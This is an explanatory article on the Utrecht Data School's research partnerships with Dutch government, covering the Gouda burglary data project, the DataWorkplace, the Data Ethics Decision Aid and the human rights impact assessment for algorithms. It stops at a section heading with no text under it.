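# The Utrecht Data School and its research partnerships with Dutch government

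## How the School works with government, with Gouda as an example

The Utrecht Data School, now called Data School, is a research and teaching group at Utrecht University. It studies datafication, the recording of more and more of social life as data that people can store and analyse, and mainly how this affects government and public debate. Its researchers do much of this work inside the organisations they study, on projects that those organisations help define and usually pay for. Its partners have included cities, provinces, ministries, broadcasters and charities. Such partnerships produced two instruments for Dutch officials. The School developed the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) with the City of Utrecht, and it helped write a human rights assessment for algorithms (IAMA) for the Ministry of the Interior.

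Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a lecturer in media studies, and Thomas Boeschoten, then a master's student, founded the School in 2013. Boeschoten was unhappy that his degree contained so little data analysis, as Schäfer and van Schie recount in *Utrecht Data School* (2019). The university had no money for a course on the subject, so the two asked outside organisations to pay for one in exchange for applied research by students.

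The money made the course possible, but the founders soon valued the access to government more. In his chapter of Schäfer, van Es and Lauriault's *Collaborative Research in the Datafied Society* (2024), Schäfer explains that the projects let students and researchers into places where officials were making decisions about data. Much of what matters there never reaches a published document, such as the habits people pick up from a particular tool or the opinions they hold for a month and then drop, so researchers have to be present to notice it.

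The School ran informally for its first two years. Schäfer used one seminar group from his teaching load, and Boeschoten worked as a student assistant in a post the department had not budgeted for. In 2019 the School was still officially a project within the Department of Media and Culture Studies, but by 2024 it reported directly to the deans of the humanities and science faculties. It is now part of the university's Centre for Digital Humanities and lists a team of thirteen, including student assistants. Schäfer is the lead for the science faculty and Karin van Es for humanities.

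### Entrepreneurial research

Schäfer and van Schie call their way of working entrepreneurial research. The School offers organisations services and products to gain access to them and study them, and the fees help pay for the research.

The School takes on paid work in order to learn about the client, whereas a consultant sells advice and learns about the client only as a by-product. Universities usually make money from research by discovering something and then selling it through a patent, a licence or a new company. The School sells its services first and draws its findings from the work. Schäfer and van Schie describe these commercial services as "methodological vehicles". The method belongs with participatory observation, in which researchers study a group while taking part in its activities.

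Schäfer's favourite precedent is a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile factory, and with it most of its jobs, around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel wanted to know what unemployment did to people. Their team organised a clothing drive, gave sewing classes and held health consultations. The villagers needed this help, and by giving it the researchers learned how the villagers lived. People who trusted the team also agreed to keep diaries of their time and records of their spending.

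In practice, entrepreneurial research is closer to consultancy than its definition suggests. A paid workshop looks much the same whoever runs it, and the School licenses DEDA to others who want to use it commercially. The difference is whether the work also produces research. Schäfer and van Schie admit that this was hard at first, when the founders were so busy building the network and the course that they published less than they wanted to. They still call combining practical work with academic research their biggest challenge.

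### From first meeting to final report

Dutch universities distinguish three streams of research money: their own budget, grants from national and European research funders, and income from companies, charities, government bodies and other outside parties. The School relies mostly on the third. The university supplies offices, computing, administration and part of the teaching costs, and the School aims to cover its costs without making a profit.

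Project fees are more flexible than a grant with fixed budget lines. The School can use them to hire someone, to free a lecturer from teaching or to send a junior researcher to a conference. But relying on fees also makes planning very difficult. In 2019 most projects ran for three to six months, and the School couldn't send an invoice until about halfway through. Employees tended to leave after two years, because the university avoided permanent contracts and other employers made them attractive offers. Schäfer and van Schie reject their colleagues' usual assumption that the main danger is dependence on the paying partners.

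When choosing partners, the School considers whether the project serves its research interests, whether students will learn from it, and whether it is ethically acceptable. The School prefers public administration, public media and public space, but it made an exception for the Walraven Group, a company that sells fasteners to the construction industry, after first turning it away. Walraven was willing to open its complete database of more than 10,000 products, and senior managers gave the students a lot of their time.

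The School has ended other conversations early on ethical grounds. A manager at a large European bank wanted the School to match the bank's defaulting debtors with their social media contacts, on the theory that friends of defaulters are also bad risks. The School declined. It also broke off contact with the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted comments on an ethical framework, because the researchers considered the department itself unethical. Any member of the School's management team can veto a partner without giving a reason.

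A candidate that passes this stage has at least three meetings with the School. At the first, the organisation's staff describe which data they collect, what they do with them and what they plan to do next. The School treats this as a kind of fieldwork, because the answers reveal much about what the organisation expects from big data. The School then explains that students will experiment and make mistakes, that the partner must give them time and access, and that it refuses projects that would prevent it from publishing academic work. Schäfer and colleagues report that the two sides may agree to delay publication or omit certain details when findings are sensitive.

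The second meeting is for drafting research questions and a plan, which the School uses to prepare a cost estimate. The third takes place about two months before the project starts and brings together the people who will do the work. They write a problem statement for the students and go through data management and privacy law. They also decide where the students will work and whose computers they will use. Some projects require a police clearance certificate.

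The contract commits the School to its best effort, not to a polished product, which is the university's standard condition for contract research. Partners used to commercial suppliers have to adjust to this somewhat, although the fee is correspondingly small. The condition also benefits the research, because a team that finds the data can't answer the question has still met its obligations and so has less reason to overstate a weak result.

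Students do most of the work. Each half-year the School runs a practical course with three partners. For the first three months the students learn to collect, clean, analyse and visualise data. Some come from computer science or artificial intelligence, and others first have to learn to use Excel. In the next three months they carry out the partner's project, usually on site, and meet weekly with the other teams. They present the results at a symposium and write a research report. Master's students can also become "embedded research assistants", who spend four days a week at the partner organisation and one day at the School. The partner pays a market rate for the student and for the School's supervision.

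### The Gouda burglary project

Gouda, a city in the province of South Holland, had a persistent burglary problem. In 2016 it recorded 20 burglaries per 1,000 homes, more than twice the average for the police region of The Hague, according to van Dijk and Bloeme (2020), in *Probleemgerichte aanpak van woninginbraak in Goverwelle, Gouda*, an evaluation for the police. That May, the city council voted 31 to 2 for a plan to tackle burglary that was to include new and perhaps unorthodox measures. A data science experiment with students fitted this openness to new methods.

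The city had already analysed its data on offenders, victims and the addresses involved, but not on the surroundings. In 2018 a team of four students set out to learn whether burglars preferred certain kinds of streets and houses. They gathered data on weather and time, the quality of neighbourhoods, social cohesion, and how safe residents felt, and combined more than twenty municipal datasets with the local police's burglary records. The factors they examined included trees, street lamps, dog ownership, neighbourhood WhatsApp groups, and whether a house's kitchen faced the street or the garden.

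Some records contained postcodes and house numbers, which can identify a household. The data protection officers of the city and the police therefore helped plan the research, and the students could analyse the sensitive data only on the city council's computers, inside its building.

Three factors correlated with more burglaries: the number of trees, the presence of WhatsApp groups and the location of the kitchen. Schäfer and van Schie caution that not all of these correlations point to a cause. Residents use the WhatsApp groups to warn one another about suspicious people, so the groups are unlikely to attract burglars. It is more likely that burglaries lead residents to form groups. As local evidence of this, Van Dijk and Bloeme describe how groups sprang up in Goverwelle, the district with the most burglaries, after the city and police had held information evenings about the problem.

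The students had a possible causal explanation for the link with kitchens. If the kitchen faces the street, the living room faces the garden, so in the evening residents sit at the back of the house and do not see what is happening at the front. This is plausible, but it covers only evening burglaries, and van Dijk and Bloeme draw attention to the daytime, when most people in Goverwelle had driven to work and the streets were almost empty. Houses with street-side kitchens may also be similar in age, type or price. A proper test would compare burgled and unburgled houses of the same type and separate evening from daytime break-ins. Trees are even harder to interpret, because they may hide burglars or may simply be more common in neighbourhoods that attract burglars for some other reason.

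A search this broad can also produce correlations by chance. If a team tests twenty unrelated factors at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, the probability that at least one looks significant by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Schäfer and van Schie's summary gives neither the strength of the correlations nor any significance levels, so the three factors are best read as leads. A list of correlations cannot fully support the students' subtitle, "A data-driven approach to prediction and prevention".

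The project also found that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, divided Gouda into districts differently from the city itself, which misrepresented the burglary figures in two cases. Anyone who combined the two sources without checking would have mapped crime in the city incorrectly. For a group that studies how government uses data, this may well have been the project's most solid finding. The statistics office promised to adopt the city's boundaries.

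Afterwards the city administration and the local police agreed to keep using the students' methods of analysis for two years. This shows that they were interested in the methods, but not that the analyses prevented any burglaries. Burglaries fell from 20 per 1,000 homes in 2016 to 8 in 2019, but the timing gives little reason to credit the students. In Goverwelle the number fell from 160 in 2016 to 61 in 2018, the year of their report, and then only to 53 in 2019. Police and city officials mostly credited the arrest or close supervision of repeat offenders, including members of a criminal family whom the authorities had targeted intensively from the summer of 2017.

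Better lighting and lockable gates on back paths, both changes to the surroundings, probably helped too. But the police had already pointed to dark back paths in their own 2017 analysis, and the city chose the spots by walking the streets with professionals and residents.

The students' question was still a sensible one. DSP-groep's *Evaluatie kadernota veiligheid gemeente Gouda* (2018), a consultancy's review of the city's safety policy, counted 68 measures, of which 42 were aimed at offenders and only 10 at the environment. The imbalance was smaller in the category that includes burglary, where 10 of the 22 measures were aimed at offenders and 6 at the environment. DSP-groep advised the city to pay more attention to places. The city's next policy, *Kadernota Integraal veiligheidsbeleid 2019* (2022), increased the focus on offenders but also provided for pruning, lighting and closing off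 back paths. Pruning would fit the students' finding about trees, but it is also a standard measure against burglary, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the project influenced the policy.

### The DataWorkplace

A student project of a few months can show an official something interesting about a dataset, but it can hardly change how a city works with data. Martiene Branderhorst, Gouda's city manager, and Schäfer came together over roughly this problem after one of the School's lectures. According to Utrecht University's *Transdisciplinary research requires commitment*, they asked Albert Meijer, a professor of public innovation at Utrecht, to join them, and the result was the DataWorkplace (Datawerkplaats), a research collaboration between the university and several local and regional governments.

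The Dutch Research Council rejected a grant application from the DataWorkplace's members because it judged that the project had limited ability to connect with stakeholders, but the stakeholders then funded the project themselves. The council later presented the DataWorkplace as an example of research with alternative funding. The members say in their chapter of the 2024 book that they wear this "as a badge of honour".

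Sources disagree about when the cooperation began. Schäfer and van Schie mention a two-year project with three municipalities and South Holland that started in September 2018. But Data School's *Opening DataWorkplace* (2019) dates the cooperation from January 2019, with an opening event on 18 September that year, and later accounts also give early 2019. The municipalities of Gouda, Almere and Woerden and the province of South Holland took part until the end of 2020. Woerden then left, and Amersfoort, Zuidplas and the province of Utrecht joined for a second round. By 2024 Gouda was no longer a partner, and a third round was under way with the cities of Amersfoort and Utrecht and the provinces of Utrecht, North Brabant and South Holland.

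Unlike in the School's short projects, a steering committee of professors and senior officials chooses what the DataWorkplace studies. Researchers then design each study with officials who deal with the problem in their daily work. Utrecht University's *Dataworkplace* describes two initial lines of research, one on what governments can do about digitalisation and one on the skills they need in house. The partners share results with each other, so a small municipality can benefit from research it could not afford alone.

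Meijer insists that this "is not commissioned research", because both sides contribute knowledge. That fairly describes how the partners set the questions, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole relationship. Gouda received a subsidy from A&O fonds for two DataWorkplace studies. In the municipality's account of that subsidy, *Eindrapportage Datagericht (net)werken*, Vermeer (2020) writes that a student did one of the studies under the university's supervision while the municipality led the project. Vermeer also confirms, as a client would of a supplier, that the university delivered its services as agreed. Both descriptions were probably true, and officials on the steering committee probably saw the arrangement differently from those who kept the accounts.

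Branderhorst and the other partners did not want more reports, so the researchers turned their findings into instruments, meaning practical aids that officials could use without them. The first round yielded five:

- Data Team Start, which came out of the work in Gouda, is a session of about four hours for a team that is about to begin a data project. The members sit around a large poster and work through assignments about how they cooperate and which skills they have or lack.
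- The Checklist Samen Data Delen ("sharing data together") is for organisations that want to pool data on a social problem. Their answers to its questions become material for a project plan.
- The Data Ethics Awareness Test, developed for South Holland, measures how much attention people throughout an organisation pay to ethical issues in data projects.
- A set of guidelines and a workshop deal with dashboards, the screens on which managers follow figures. The research behind them found that nobody had explicitly told officials what the dashboard was for, although they expected it to solve policy problems.
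- A discussion guide helps teams that work partly or wholly online.

The discussion guide shows how the partners' needs could redirect a study. A student was shadowing ten employees of South Holland to see how digital technology was changing their work when the Covid-19 pandemic sent everyone home. The student and the officials noticed that collaboration, contact and creativity all suffered, so they changed the study's subject. The resulting guide, Datawerkplaats' *Zinvol digitaal (en hybride) samenwerken* (2020), takes a team through six dilemmas and ends with agreements about how its members will work together.

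After a year, Utrecht University's *Democracy and citizenship in times of digital transformation* reported that the other partners were also using Data Team Start. Krista Ettlinger, a researcher on the project, later evaluated it and found that officials had taken an equal part in the research and liked the instruments, but their organisations were not using them systematically. The 2024 chapter, which Ettlinger wrote with Schäfer, Meijer and Branderhorst, confirms that very few instruments remained in use for long. These insiders are judging their own work and give no usage figures, but they have little reason to invent such a failure, so their finding is more credible than the optimistic early report.

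Ettlinger first thought this happened because organisations needed an extra round of learning, in which they adapted each instrument to their own circumstances. Early results were positive, but learning alone was not enough. It also seemed to matter whether an instrument fitted the organisation's larger strategy or had a place in a particular programme's working process. Gouda wrote the instruments into its vision for data-driven work. Elsewhere, busy officials had trouble finding the time and authority to introduce them, and an instrument that addressed one organisation's problem was often of little relevance to another. Partners also exchanged less knowledge with each other than planned, because it tended to pass between the university and one organisation at a time.

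Close cooperation also caused problems for the researchers. Partners complained that students came and went too quickly to achieve anything lasting. One junior researcher ended up finding addresses and sending emails for an official's event unrelated to the research. The group gradually stopped treating instruments as its main product and put more effort into understanding particular situations, which it then explained to the other partners in presentations, posters and papers.

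DEDA and CODIO, a workshop that helps officials apply principles of good governance to digital projects, were the two instruments that did get successfully adopted elsewhere. Staff trained at Utrecht University run the workshops for both, and the 2024 chapter suggests that they succeeded because they were better supported and more thoroughly developed. But support cannot fully explain the difference, because Data Team Start also came with a manual for facilitators, and Gouda had planned training sessions for it.

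## The Data Ethics Decision Aid, made with the City of Utrecht

DEDA is older than the DataWorkplace. In 2016 Martin Jansen, the City of Utrecht's manager for data-driven management, commissioned the School to develop a guideline on data ethics. According to Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, the city's analysts and the School's researchers had both noticed how little guidance there was on using data responsibly. Privacy law covered only part of the problem. The launch announcement, Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*, mentions Dutch cities that let companies track people in the streets through their phones' wifi signals, which alarmed residents when they found out.

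School employees and students of applied ethics spent almost a year studying how the city worked with data. They talked with its analysts, project managers and privacy officer. Aline Franzke, then a master's student, turned what they learned into a structured group discussion. The commission evidently did not cover all the costs. Schäfer and van Schie write that the School itself paid an employee for almost a year to develop the prototype, and that the investment took two years to prove a success.

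The first prototype was much like a list of values and rules and gave officials little help with particular projects. In *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) describe basing it on eight interviews, mostly with city staff, and then revising it with the same people in focus groups. The officials wanted fewer questions and less work to do alone, so the list became a poster that a team could discuss around a table.

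In November 2016 ten researchers tried out the first stable version and were largely satisfied, but they turned out to be a poor test audience. The last step was to consider the project from the viewpoint of several moral theories, and Franzke (2017), in *Data Ethics Decision Aid*, devoted pages of the manual to utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, virtue ethics and two other positions. The researchers managed this step easily, but it confused civil servants, who rarely have training in philosophy.

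In version 2.0 participants instead compared the project with the values of their own organisation. This made DEDA easier to use but removed an outside standard. A group that judges a project by its own organisation's values will struggle to notice when those values are the problem. Franzke and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that two teams may resolve the same case differently. They hope decisions in concrete cases will eventually lead to more general rules.

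### How a session runs

The current version, 4.0, consists of a poster and a handbook. In the *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook*, Schäfer and Franzke (2026) recommend seating four to eight people around each poster and allowing three to four hours. The organiser chooses a real project with possible ethical pitfalls and invites people from different disciplines. Utrecht Data School's *Op weg naar een datagedreven gemeente* (2021), a study of how municipalities run data projects, gives a more detailed list of participants: a data analyst, the project leader, a policy adviser, a communications adviser, the privacy or data protection officer, someone with practical experience of the subject, and perhaps a politician. If an outside company is building the system, it should send someone too. The project should still be in development, because a group can do little about a problem it finds in a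 finished system.

Participants begin by writing down a few personal and organisational values, which they put aside for later. They then work through two blocks of questions. The technical block covers data sources, algorithms, anonymisation, visualisation, and access and reuse. Under data sources, they check whether the data leave out any group of people, and whether a neutral-looking item is a proxy that indirectly reveals a protected characteristic. Low literacy, for example, can be a proxy for a person's origin. Under algorithms, they discuss whether anyone can explain how the system reaches its results, and how far an employee may depart from them.

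The social block covers privacy, bias, transparent communication, organisation and future scenarios. Here participants also discuss their gut feelings about the project, which Schäfer and Franzke consider useful even when unfounded, because outsiders may well react the same way. The future scenarios theme includes function creep, the use of information for something other than its original purpose. For example, an office might introduce entry passes for security and later use them to monitor individual employees.

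Participants then return to their values, and each sticks theirs on the poster where the project reflects them best and explains the choice. A value that fits nowhere may be irrelevant to the project, as loyalty is to one that counts passers-by anonymously. But if someone wrote down transparency and the answers describe a project that is not transparent at all, the group discusses what to change. Four closing questions lead to the next steps.

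Throughout the session, participants write their answers on sticky notes. If they lack the information to answer a question, finding it becomes an action point. The finished poster can be the basis for a report on the project, including why the team decided against certain things.

Franzke and colleagues insist that DEDA is not a checklist, because every question needs an extensive answer and a group has to discuss it. The wording alone does not ensure this. Several questions in version 2.0, such as whether the project uses personal data, could be answered in one word, and the answer sheets in version 1.0 had boxes for yes and no. The moderator does most to prevent quick answers, by asking critical questions and stopping the group from postponing everything difficult. The School therefore required a facilitator for an organisation's first session. The layout of version 2.0 also helped. Its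 questions ran in a spiral, so nobody could read them all from one seat and participants had to read them aloud to each other. The designers hoped that this would also weaken the hierarchy between managers and their staff.

A DPIA has the narrower purpose of identifying privacy risks in advance. European law requires one when a project's use of personal data poses a high risk to the people concerned. DEDA also suits projects without personal data, and it covers questions that a DPIA leaves out, such as which values a project affects. The answers can help complete a DPIA but do not replace it. Data protection officers often tell the School that a DEDA session makes the DPIA quicker and easier.

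Version 1.0 had 29 numbered questions and a list of values, including creativity and "peace and the good life". Participants now supply their own values. Informed consent no longer has its own section, and newer themes include employees' loss of skills to technology, their tendency to trust automated results, and the project's effect on the climate. A question about evaluation came from outside the School, from van Wijk, who suggested it in 2019 after examining three organisations that had used DEDA. The poster for version 3.1, Utrecht Data School's *De Ethische Data Assistent* (2022), includes a question about when the evaluation will take place.

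### The debt-risk algorithm

In October 2018 a small municipality where relatively many residents had money problems held a DEDA session about a planned algorithm to identify people at high risk of financial trouble, so that officials could offer help before bankruptcy. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) report in *Public Values and Technological Change* that the group first agreed that the goal was to improve citizens' wellbeing. Over three hours the participants kept returning to the resident's point of view. They realised that an official who turned up unannounced with an offer of help could seem patronising and invasive. One participant said that officials had to approach people "without labels or judgement" and make an offer with no obligation.

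Siffels and colleagues describe this discussion of values but not the group's technical answers. The themes in the current handbook indicate what such a group has to work out, starting with the data. Residents may have given the municipality their details for another purpose, such as applying for a benefit, and people who never ask the municipality for anything may hardly appear in its records.

Next comes the question of how to measure the algorithm's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a municipality's 20,000 adults will get into serious debt, and that the algorithm flags 1,500 people, of whom 700 are among that 1,000. The handbook explains three measures that a team could use:

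- Precision is the share of flagged people who really are at risk: 700 / 1,500, or about 47 per cent. The other 800 would get a visit they did not need.
- Recall is the share of people at risk whom the algorithm finds: 700 / 1,000, or 70 per cent. It would miss 300.
- Accuracy is the share of all adults whom it classifies correctly. That is the 700 plus the 18,200 people it rightly leaves alone, out of 20,000, or 94.5 per cent.

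The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an algorithm that flagged nobody would score 95 per cent. The choice of measure is partly ethical, since a group worried about intrusive visits would focus on precision, while a group worried about missing people in need would focus on recall.

The social questions would raise further problems. If officials mostly visit people the algorithm has flagged, they will mostly discover debts among those people. A later version trained on these visits will then flag the same kind of person again, creating a feedback loop. Benefit fraud investigators could also want to use the list of residents with probable money problems, which would be function creep. Since the algorithm would profile individuals' finances, the municipality would almost certainly need a DPIA.

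When the group returned to its values, it would have trouble placing "without labels" on the poster, because an algorithm that picks out high-risk residents labels them by design. The group could look for a less intrusive plan, such as inviting every resident to a free financial check, or decide that early help justifies the label. DEDA does not settle that choice, but it makes the conflict harder to overlook.

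### Field notes from eleven workshops

The School also uses the session as fieldwork, which makes it an example of entrepreneurial research. At least two researchers attend, which leaves time to take notes as well as moderate. They write down what participants say, how they justify their decisions, what moral views they express or imply, and how they treat each other. Afterwards the researchers compare and document their notes and enter them in NVivo, a program for sorting qualitative data. More than one person then codes each set of notes there, labelling passages by subject.

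Siffels and colleagues used notes from 11 workshops, although the School had by then held workshops with more than sixty organisations. They developed most of their labels from the notes and took the others from Mark Moore's theory of public management, in which a public manager has to balance the value a project should create, the organisation's capacity to carry it out, and the political and public support for it. The chapter does not explain why they chose these workshops, and each client selected its own participants. The findings are therefore better evidence that certain problems exist than of how common they are.

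Many of these problems began with weak data skills. At one large municipality, participants did not understand the difference between anonymisation, which is irreversible, and pseudonymisation, which someone with the key can reverse. At another, where people with data skills sat with people who knew the subject, the discussion flowed easily. Expertise also went unused. One data protection officer first heard of a project at the workshop and told the researchers afterwards that he would never approve it.

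Municipalities without enough expertise relied on consultants and developers, who could often negotiate full or partial ownership of the data. In the project that the data protection officer rejected, an outside company had chosen the techniques, and nobody from the municipality could explain why they were necessary. A team in that position can't judge whether the method is proportionate or justify it to residents.

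Responsibility was often unclear too. An alderman or alderwoman, a member of the municipal executive, was usually formally responsible, but participants in several organisations doubted that this person understood the project. At one municipality, the same employee often had several roles in a data project because nobody had divided them up.

Civil servants also made political decisions without noticing. At a session in September 2018, a large government organisation discussed a plan to modernise its website, which looked uncontroversial. One option was to show each visitor a version tailored to their needs. The participants soon saw that citizens would no longer have equal access to government information, and that someone would have to decide who saw what. They concluded that they had no mandate for this and that politicians should discuss it. This is probably the chapter's best example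 of a session changing how a group understood its project.

Siffels and colleagues were impressed by how readily civil servants thought about the public interest, especially compared with employees of the few companies they had worked with. At one company, a participant suggested pretending, for the sake of efficiency, that the clients did not matter. But the researchers observed all this in sessions they had organised around ethics, with moderators who helped participants recognise values. People may well pay less attention to citizens at an ordinary project meeting.

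Some participants used DEDA for ethics washing, that is, to make a project look acceptable or to avoid a wider debate about it. The council of a large municipality had ordered an ethical assessment of every data project, and project managers there called the workshop a "moetje", something they had to do. In one session participants thought answering all the questions would make their projects ethically sound. When problems came up, they looked for a better way to present the project, for instance as a pilot. These sessions took place late in development, when it was hard to change anything except the presentation.

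The examples come from three workshops. One of them, on 13 February 2019, is also cited as an example of a discussion that flowed well because people had the right skills. Better data skills may help officials recognise ethical problems, but apparently do not motivate them to look for these problems.

The School responded by explaining what DEDA cannot do. Its moderators, who see themselves as honest brokers, told participants that a session can reveal problems but cannot replace a political or public debate. They also refused to make decisions for a group or confirm that its project was right. Siffels and colleagues write that most participants accepted this, though some workshops still ended with participants asking the researchers how to implement the results. A municipality can still truthfully announce that a project has been through DEDA, even though the School has not approved it.

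### The 2021 study of municipalities

A study with VNG, the Association of Netherlands Municipalities, was supposed to show DEDA in practice over a longer period. Seven municipalities joined in late 2019, and researchers planned to spend time inside each of them. Then the pandemic sent officials home. Hilversum withdrew, which left Almere, The Hague, Eindhoven, Heusden, Leeuwarden and Rotterdam, and only three of these held a DEDA workshop, two of them online. Some projects were not ready for one in any case. The researchers therefore relied largely on documents and interviews and asked a broader question, about what a municipality needs before it can run a data project responsibly. They identified five preconditions:

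- The project needs a clear purpose. One participant described analysts who had to find a needle in a haystack without knowing what the needle looked like, because an alderman's assignment was too vague.
- The team must be able to explain why it chose this project over another, and everyone must know who is in charge.
- Analysts and policy staff need a common language. Experienced policymakers often did not know what to ask an analyst.
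- Politicians need to be involved. Civil servants hesitated to approach them for fear that they would obstruct a project to avoid bad publicity, and the politicians rarely took the initiative.
- The privacy or data protection officer should take part from the start. At one municipality a refusal by this officer would have ended a project that had been running for two years.

These preconditions closely match the problems in the eleven workshops. The match is reassuring, but the same research group did both studies, and three people worked on both publications. The School also recommends DEDA, its own product, for sensitive projects. It bases this recommendation on three workshops, its earlier experience and van Wijk's research.

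According to the study, the idea of using DEDA in an organisation nearly always comes from one employee or a small group who have noticed that nobody is giving direction on ethics, and almost never from politicians. The School warns that without support from management and politicians, the enthusiasm after a workshop is likely to fade quickly.

### Uptake and effect

VNG obtained a licence to use DEDA to raise awareness of data ethics among the country's municipalities, which then numbered 355. A consultancy and one of DEDA's main developers, who works freelance, also have licences. Utrecht Holding, the university's commercial arm, issues the licences, and the School trains the licensees to lead sessions. This suits the School, which could not meet the demand alone and has little interest in running workshops that yield no research.

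Zaanstad, a municipality near Amsterdam, adopted DEDA without any contact with the School and made it compulsory for all predictive data projects. Its policy dates from September 2017. Utrecht's governing parties made ethical reviews of data projects mandatory in 2018. Such rules are the clearest sign of DEDA's success with government, but they can also turn a session into a "moetje". An organisation that makes sessions compulsory probably needs to schedule them early, while the team can still change the design.

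By early 2024 Muis, the School's team manager, had given at least two hundred workshops and lectures in more than fifty municipalities, and the poster was available in English, German, Swedish and Greek. Utrecht University (2025) announced a version for media companies, which the School was developing with the publisher DPG Media for use from 2026.

There is less evidence that DEDA works. Franzke and colleagues collected 136 questionnaires at 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Before and after the session, participants rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects". Their ratings rose on all five, and most among those who had started lowest, though they also had the most room to improve. But participants were judging their own knowledge, and there was no comparison group. The survey shows that they felt better informed when they left,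 but not that they built better projects.

The workshop notes cannot settle this either. Researchers usually saw a project once, near its start, and Siffels and colleagues say they do not know how organisations carried out their decisions. The group itself is responsible for its action points. Licensees are supposed to help the School collect data on DEDA's impact, but in 2021 Franzke and colleagues still had too little information to tell whether sessions led by others produced similar results.

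## The human rights assessment for algorithms, made for the Ministry of the Interior

The background to IAMA is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly accusing thousands of parents of fraud and ordering them to repay their benefits. This drove many families into debt, and the authority's algorithms also led to racial profiling. Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible* presents IAMA as a way to help prevent a repeat. The ministry commissioned IAMA, and Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights at the university, wrote it in 2021 with Schäfer, Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan of the School.

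In October of that year, Amnesty International published a report on the scandal, concluding that the algorithms had violated human rights and that officials still had no duty to identify such risks in advance. Amnesty wanted a binding human rights test, whereas IAMA was voluntary.

It is not entirely clear how much IAMA drew on the School's earlier work with municipalities. The evidence that it did is mostly that three of its four authors came from the School and that IAMA, like DEDA, is a group discussion among people from different professions. Muis said that "really everyone involved needs to be at the table". The university does not credit DEDA or any municipal project in its account.

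DEDA and IAMA differ most in the standard that participants apply. Participants using DEDA rely on their own values and those of their organisation. With IAMA, they also consider rights that the constitution and treaties guarantee regardless of the organisation's views.

### The four parts

Version 1 had 57 questions. Bron, in a student thesis, describes it as a 95-page PDF for a team of up to sixteen different professions. It had four parts:

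- Part 1, "why" (8 questions), covers the problem, the goal, the public values at stake, the legal basis and the division of responsibilities.
- Part 2, "what" (23 questions), covers the data and the algorithm, including accuracy, bias and security.
- Part 3, "how" (19 questions), covers what happens to the algorithm's output: the role of employees, the effects on citizens, communication and auditing.
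- Part 4, "human rights" (7 questions), covers which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and whether the organisation can justify this.

The order matters, because a team that has not explained its problem in Part 1 cannot judge in Part 4 whether an algorithm is necessary to solve it. At the end, the team advises whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. The responsible official or politician then decides.

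The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), keeps the four parts and adds a closing one. It recommends a group of four to seven people, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, who meet in person with a moderator. It suggests two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with time in between for legal research. The accompanying guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), advises including at least two people who understand the technology, so that the group does not depend on one person's word.

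### Part 4 and the parking scan car

*Algoritmes in actie* (Van den Berg and van Berkel, 2025), a booklet of four cases from the School, describes how several municipalities check parking with a scan car. The car drives through streets with paid parking and records number plates with a 360-degree camera. Software checks each plate against tickets and permits. If the driver has a right to park there, the system deletes the data. If not, an employee reviews the case and decides whether to issue a fine.

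One of these municipalities carried out an IAMA. The booklet gives the rights at stake and the resulting measures, but not the municipality's answers at each step. The analysis below applies the questions from version 2, which divides Part 4 into more steps, to the facts of the case.

The team first brainstorms which rights the algorithm could harm or protect, then keeps those the algorithm will realistically affect. For the scan car, the booklet lists privacy and equality. The car can both protect and harm equality. It gives every driver the same chance of a check, which is fairer to those who always pay. But it cannot recognise a disabled parking card behind a windscreen, so cardholders regularly receive fines they do not owe. A digital card linked to a number plate was meant to solve this, but it shifted the work to cardholders, who have to register again in each municipality they visit.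 The family of a disabled child with several carers may also have to switch the card between cars during the day.

Next, a lawyer checks whether existing law already settles the matter. The lawyer looks at whether the algorithm is a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act, whether it requires a DPIA, whether it makes a distinction that equal treatment law covers, whether other statutes apply, and whether courts have set criteria for such cases. If this gives a clear answer, the team can go straight to the conclusion. The municipality carried out a DPIA for the scan car. A lawyer would also need to check whether the Dutch equal treatment act for people with a disability or chronic illness covers parking enforcement.

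If the law leaves the matter open, the team estimates how serious the infringement is. It considers how close the affected aspect of the right is to foundations such as autonomy, dignity and equality, and how much of the right would remain. A far-reaching effect close to the core is serious, and a limited effect on a less important aspect is light. Mixed cases are often medium. A driver can contest a single wrong fine, but repeated fines that fall on people because they are disabled come close to the core of equality, so "medium" seems the lowest rating a team could defend.

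The rating determines how much the team must prove. A serious infringement is acceptable only if the algorithm is very effective and there is no alternative, while a small improvement can be enough to justify a light one.

To judge effectiveness, the team returns to the goals from Part 1. Municipalities wanted the scan car to make enforcement faster and more accurate. A count of scanned plates could show that enforcement is faster. To show that it is more accurate, a municipality would need to know how many fines it later cancels, preferably with separate figures for cardholders.

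To assess necessity, the team considers whether other means would infringe rights less. For example, wardens on foot can see a card behind a windscreen, though they check fewer cars. The team also considers whether it could change the algorithm or how employees use it, and lists the risks that would remain after any changes. If it finds the algorithm unreasonable at either of these steps, it has to stop and return to the design stage.

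The last step is to weigh the interests that the algorithm serves against those it harms. In version 1 this was the final question of Part 4. Version 2 moves it to the closing part, where the team also considers costs, the environment and other interests that are not rights. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can do this entirely rationally, because things like privacy and cost savings are so hard to compare. The responsible official or politician must then knowingly accept or reject the remaining risks.

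The measures the booklet reports from the real assessment mainly concern privacy. The municipality carried out the DPIA and cannot link a scanned plate to a person. Van den Berg and van Berkel acknowledge that cardholders are still at a disadvantage and conclude that human intervention remains important. But by their own account, employees already review suspected violations and cardholders still receive wrong fines. Reviewers cannot correct the mistake if they cannot see the card, and a thorough Part 4 should identify this problem.

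### Whether IAMA is compulsory

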